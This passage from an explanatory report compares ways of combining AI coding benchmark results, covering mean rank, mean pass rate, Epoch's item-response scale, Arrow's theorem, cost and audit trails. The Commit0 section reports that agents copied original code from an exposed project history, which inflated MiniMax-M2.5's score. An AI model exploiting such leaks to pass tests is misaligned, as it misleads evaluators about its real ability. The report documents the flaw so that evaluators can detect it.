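| MBPP | **64.8%** | 61.7% | 2.3 | **2.0** |
| LiveCodeBench | 74.1% | **74.8%** | 3.0 | **1.8** |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | **88.3%** | 83.9% | **1.7** | 1.8 |

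Claude's lead by mean pass rate depends on LiveCodeBench, where it passed 19 more tasks than Qwen, while Qwen's lead by mean rank depends on BigCodeBench-Hard, where it passed seven more than Claude.

Claude's lead on LiveCodeBench is better supported than Qwen's lead on BigCodeBench-Hard. The published counts limit how many LiveCodeBench tasks only one of the two models can have passed. In the case least favourable to Claude, Claude alone passed 31 tasks and Qwen alone passed 12, and a split that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the case most favourable to Qwen is a 9 to 2 split in its favour, which would happen by chance about 6.5% of the time. The differences on HumanEval and MBPP could also be due to chance. Claude's LiveCodeBench lead is the only clear difference between these two models, but it counts the same in the mean rank as Qwen's two-task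 lead on MBPP. The mean pass rate therefore gives the better-supported answer for this pair.

An average of raw scores depends most on the benchmarks whose scores vary most, which may not be the most important ones. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing each benchmark's scores by their standard deviation. Here the correction puts Qwen ahead by 0.09 standard deviations, because it magnifies the small and probably random differences on BigCodeBench-Hard.

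### Fitting an ability scale when results are missing

All of these methods are less reliable when some models lack scores on some benchmarks. If nobody had run Claude on BigCodeBench-Hard, the hardest benchmark, its mean pass rate would have been 88.3%, while Qwen's, which includes that benchmark, would have stayed at 70.7%. The OpenHands average has this weakness because it uses only the benchmarks a model has completed. The Hugging Face page therefore also shows how many benchmarks each model has completed, and the top 15 models had all completed all five.

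The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the problem with a form of item response theory that treats a whole benchmark like a single test question. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. Software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

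Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model rated 150 should therefore score 59% on the first and 72% on the second. If one model were tested only on WeirdML and scored 59%, and another were tested only on ARC-AGI and scored 72%, their averages would be 13 points apart, but the fitted scale would rate both at 150. In practice, Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it lists a model, and it gives a 90% interval for each estimate.

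The method can compare two benchmarks only if some models were tested on both, or if a chain of other benchmarks with shared models links them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)*, the paper behind the index, uses the method to track models over time and look for sudden accelerations in their capabilities. New results can slightly change an old model's score on the index even if nobody has retested it.

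A fitted scale gives more weight to benchmarks that agree with the rest. In the Darmstadt data, scores on BigCodeBench-Hard hardly rise with the models' other scores, so its slope would be near zero and it would have almost no effect on any model's estimated ability. That is sensible if its ranking is mostly noise, but if it measures a separate skill, the scale discards information a buyer might want. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low value despite being very capable in its own field.

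If all tasks have equal slopes and every model takes every task, the simplest form of item response theory ranks models by the total number of tasks passed, so finding the order doesn't require software. Claude ranks ahead, 689 to 674.

### Diversity and stability

In 2024, Zhang and Hardt described a trade-off in which more diverse benchmark suites have less stable rankings. The Darmstadt data contain a small example. HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench give fairly similar rankings. With only these three, Claude has a higher mean pass rate than Qwen, and it keeps its lead when any one of them is removed. Once BigCodeBench-Hard is added, removing LiveCodeBench is enough to put Qwen first.

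The arithmetic is simple. Claude's lead over Qwen on the four benchmarks is +3.0, −0.5, +10.9 and −4.7 points. When an evaluator swaps one of k benchmarks for another, the average lead changes by

(lead on the new benchmark − lead on the old one) / k

The two leads are almost the same in a suite of near-duplicates, so the average barely moves, but they can be far apart in a diverse suite. Averaging over more benchmarks reduces the effect, so a diverse suite needs more of them than a narrow one to be equally stable.

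A stable ranking is a poor goal by itself. A suite that contained HumanEval five times would give the same ranking however its parts were weighted. If a ranking changes when the mix of work changes, the models probably have different strengths or are too close to separate, and a narrower suite would only hide this.

### Why no method of merging rankings is perfect

Claude and Qwen each beat the other on two of the four benchmarks. Qwen has the better mean rank only because DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o finished ahead of Claude more often than ahead of Qwen. If Sharifloo and colleagues had left out those two models, Claude and Qwen would have had the same mean rank, even though neither model's scores would have changed.

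Comparing models two at a time by majority vote avoids this but can produce a circle. Suppose three benchmarks rank three models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then A beats B on two of the three benchmarks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no model comes first.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that these problems have no general solution. With three or more models, no rule that always turns a set of rankings into one consistent ranking can meet all of these demands:

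- If every benchmark puts A above B, the combined ranking does too.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the benchmarks order A and B.
- No single benchmark decides the result regardless of the others.

The mean rank fails the second demand. Using one benchmark and ignoring the rest meets the first two and fails the third.

Arrow's proof applies to methods that use only the order of the models. An average of raw scores also uses the size of the gaps, so adding or removing GPT-4o never changes the order of Claude and Qwen. But whoever averages the scores has to decide how many points on one benchmark are worth a point on another, and using equal weights is one such decision.

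### When separate scores are more useful

A single combined score is useful for shortlisting from dozens of models or tracking progress over years. It is less useful for choosing between the top models, because their different strengths can cancel out in the score.

Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 led three of the nine parts of its Intelligence Index, and five other models led the remaining six. Opus 5.5 led one of the two coding parts, FrontierCode 2.0, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led the other, Terminal-Bench 4.0. Results also varied by kind of work in *The OpenHands Index*, where Michelini and Neubig report that many models did well at fixing Python issues, while Claude models were far ahead at writing tests and GPT models led at finding information.

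Separate scores let readers apply their own weights. A reader who cares only about the skills tested by LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench-Hard would prefer Qwen to Claude if they gave BigCodeBench-Hard more than about 70% of the weight, and Claude otherwise. Artificial Analysis recommends reading its coding index together with the separate scores, because an agent can be good at explaining a codebase but less reliable at changing it.

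Separate scores are noisier than an average, though, so a reader who picks the top model in each category will sometimes pick one that scored well by chance. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a compromise, which re-estimates a model's capability from its software-engineering scores alone. The estimate has an uncertainty interval and uses the same scale as the general index, so a model at 160 for software engineering and 155 in general is better at coding than its other results would predict. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports this pattern for most generations of Claude.

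These estimates can rest on as few as two benchmarks. They also can't show whether models are improving faster at coding than at other things, since Epoch AI scales every field to rise at the same overall pace.

### Shared flaws, training and cost

Averaging scores removes errors only if they differ between benchmarks. If the same flaw adds 10 points to a model's score on every benchmark in a suite, it adds 10 points to the average too, however many benchmarks there are.

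Commit0 had a flaw that had also affected SWE-Bench Pro. A Commit0 task removes most of the code from a real project and asks the agent to rewrite it. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) explains that the project's full history was still there, so agents could copy the original code from it. After the OpenHands team removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 50.0% to 18.8% and took almost four times as long. The four other models in the table each lost about 12.5 points, or two tasks out of 16. Chance could explain a drop that small in one model, but is less likely to explain it in all four.

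In the OpenHands Index, where Commit0 counts for a fifth, the flaw had added about 6 points to MiniMax's average. A suite made only of benchmarks with exposed histories would have had a much larger error. The best protection is to mix task sources and grading methods. Artificial Analysis does this in its coding index, which uses automated tests, maintainers' criteria and written answers. But one model, GPT-6 Luna, judges answers in two of the index's three parts, so any bias it has could affect both.

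Companies can also train for a whole suite. Epoch AI acknowledges that this would make it overestimate some models, and notes some evidence that makers of open-weights models do this more aggressively. But training for several kinds of work is harder than training for one, and the mixed training described earlier did improve models broadly. Keeping tasks or answers private also helps, and Artificial Analysis bases 60% of its Intelligence Index on tests that do this. Replacing tests often helps too, but makes it harder to compare scores over time.

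Cost is a harder problem to solve. The Princeton team's first 21,730 attempts, with nine models on nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000 in computing. The highest prices per attempt have risen since then. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists that model as having the highest Intelligence Index score in November 2026, with 65 at $26.54 per task. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task.

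Keeping a set of benchmarks up to date adds to its cost. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine current parts of the Intelligence Index and 14 retired tests, including LiveCodeBench and SciCode. Few university groups could replace benchmarks at that rate.

Evaluators can avoid some of these costs by reusing published results. Epoch AI gets much of its data from other people's leaderboards and companies' reports. It also runs its own tests, partly because companies may report only their better results. Evaluators can also save money by looking at cost and score together. On SciCode, Princeton University lists two agents that both scored 9.2%, but one cost $111.11 to run and the other cost $1.74.

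### Publishing an audit trail

Ganhotra proposes that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail, a record that accompanies the scores. It should say:

- how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed
- which unstated requirements the tests enforce, such as the name of a function
- what the evaluators did to prevent and detect leaked answers
- how uncertain the scores are
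- what each model scores on any cleaner subset of the tasks

Ganhotra wants the same from companies that advertise scores on their own internal benchmarks. Much of this information already exists but hasn't been published. OpenAI reported how many tasks it found broken in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, but it didn't publish its verdict on each task. Outsiders therefore can't remove the broken tasks and recalculate the scores.

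Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found the Commit0 flaw because OpenHands publishes every action its agents take. They grouped those actions by type and noticed an unusual cluster of commands for reading a project's history, which led them to the copying. Judged by its scores alone, MiniMax-M2.5 would have looked fast and capable.

However, a detailed record can leak the answers. The next generation of models can learn from a list of unstated requirements what the tests check, and a log of a successful attempt contains a working solution. Princeton University encrypts its logs, which keeps them out of automatically collected training data, and publishes a decryption program so that researchers can still read them.

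Another organisation can check a private benchmark's scores by repeating the test. Artificial Analysis ran Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 in its own harness and got 46% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with Cognition's 45.5% and 42.8%. The similar results are good evidence that Cognition reported its scores fairly, but they are no evidence that the tasks are sound, because both companies used the same tasks and grading criteria.
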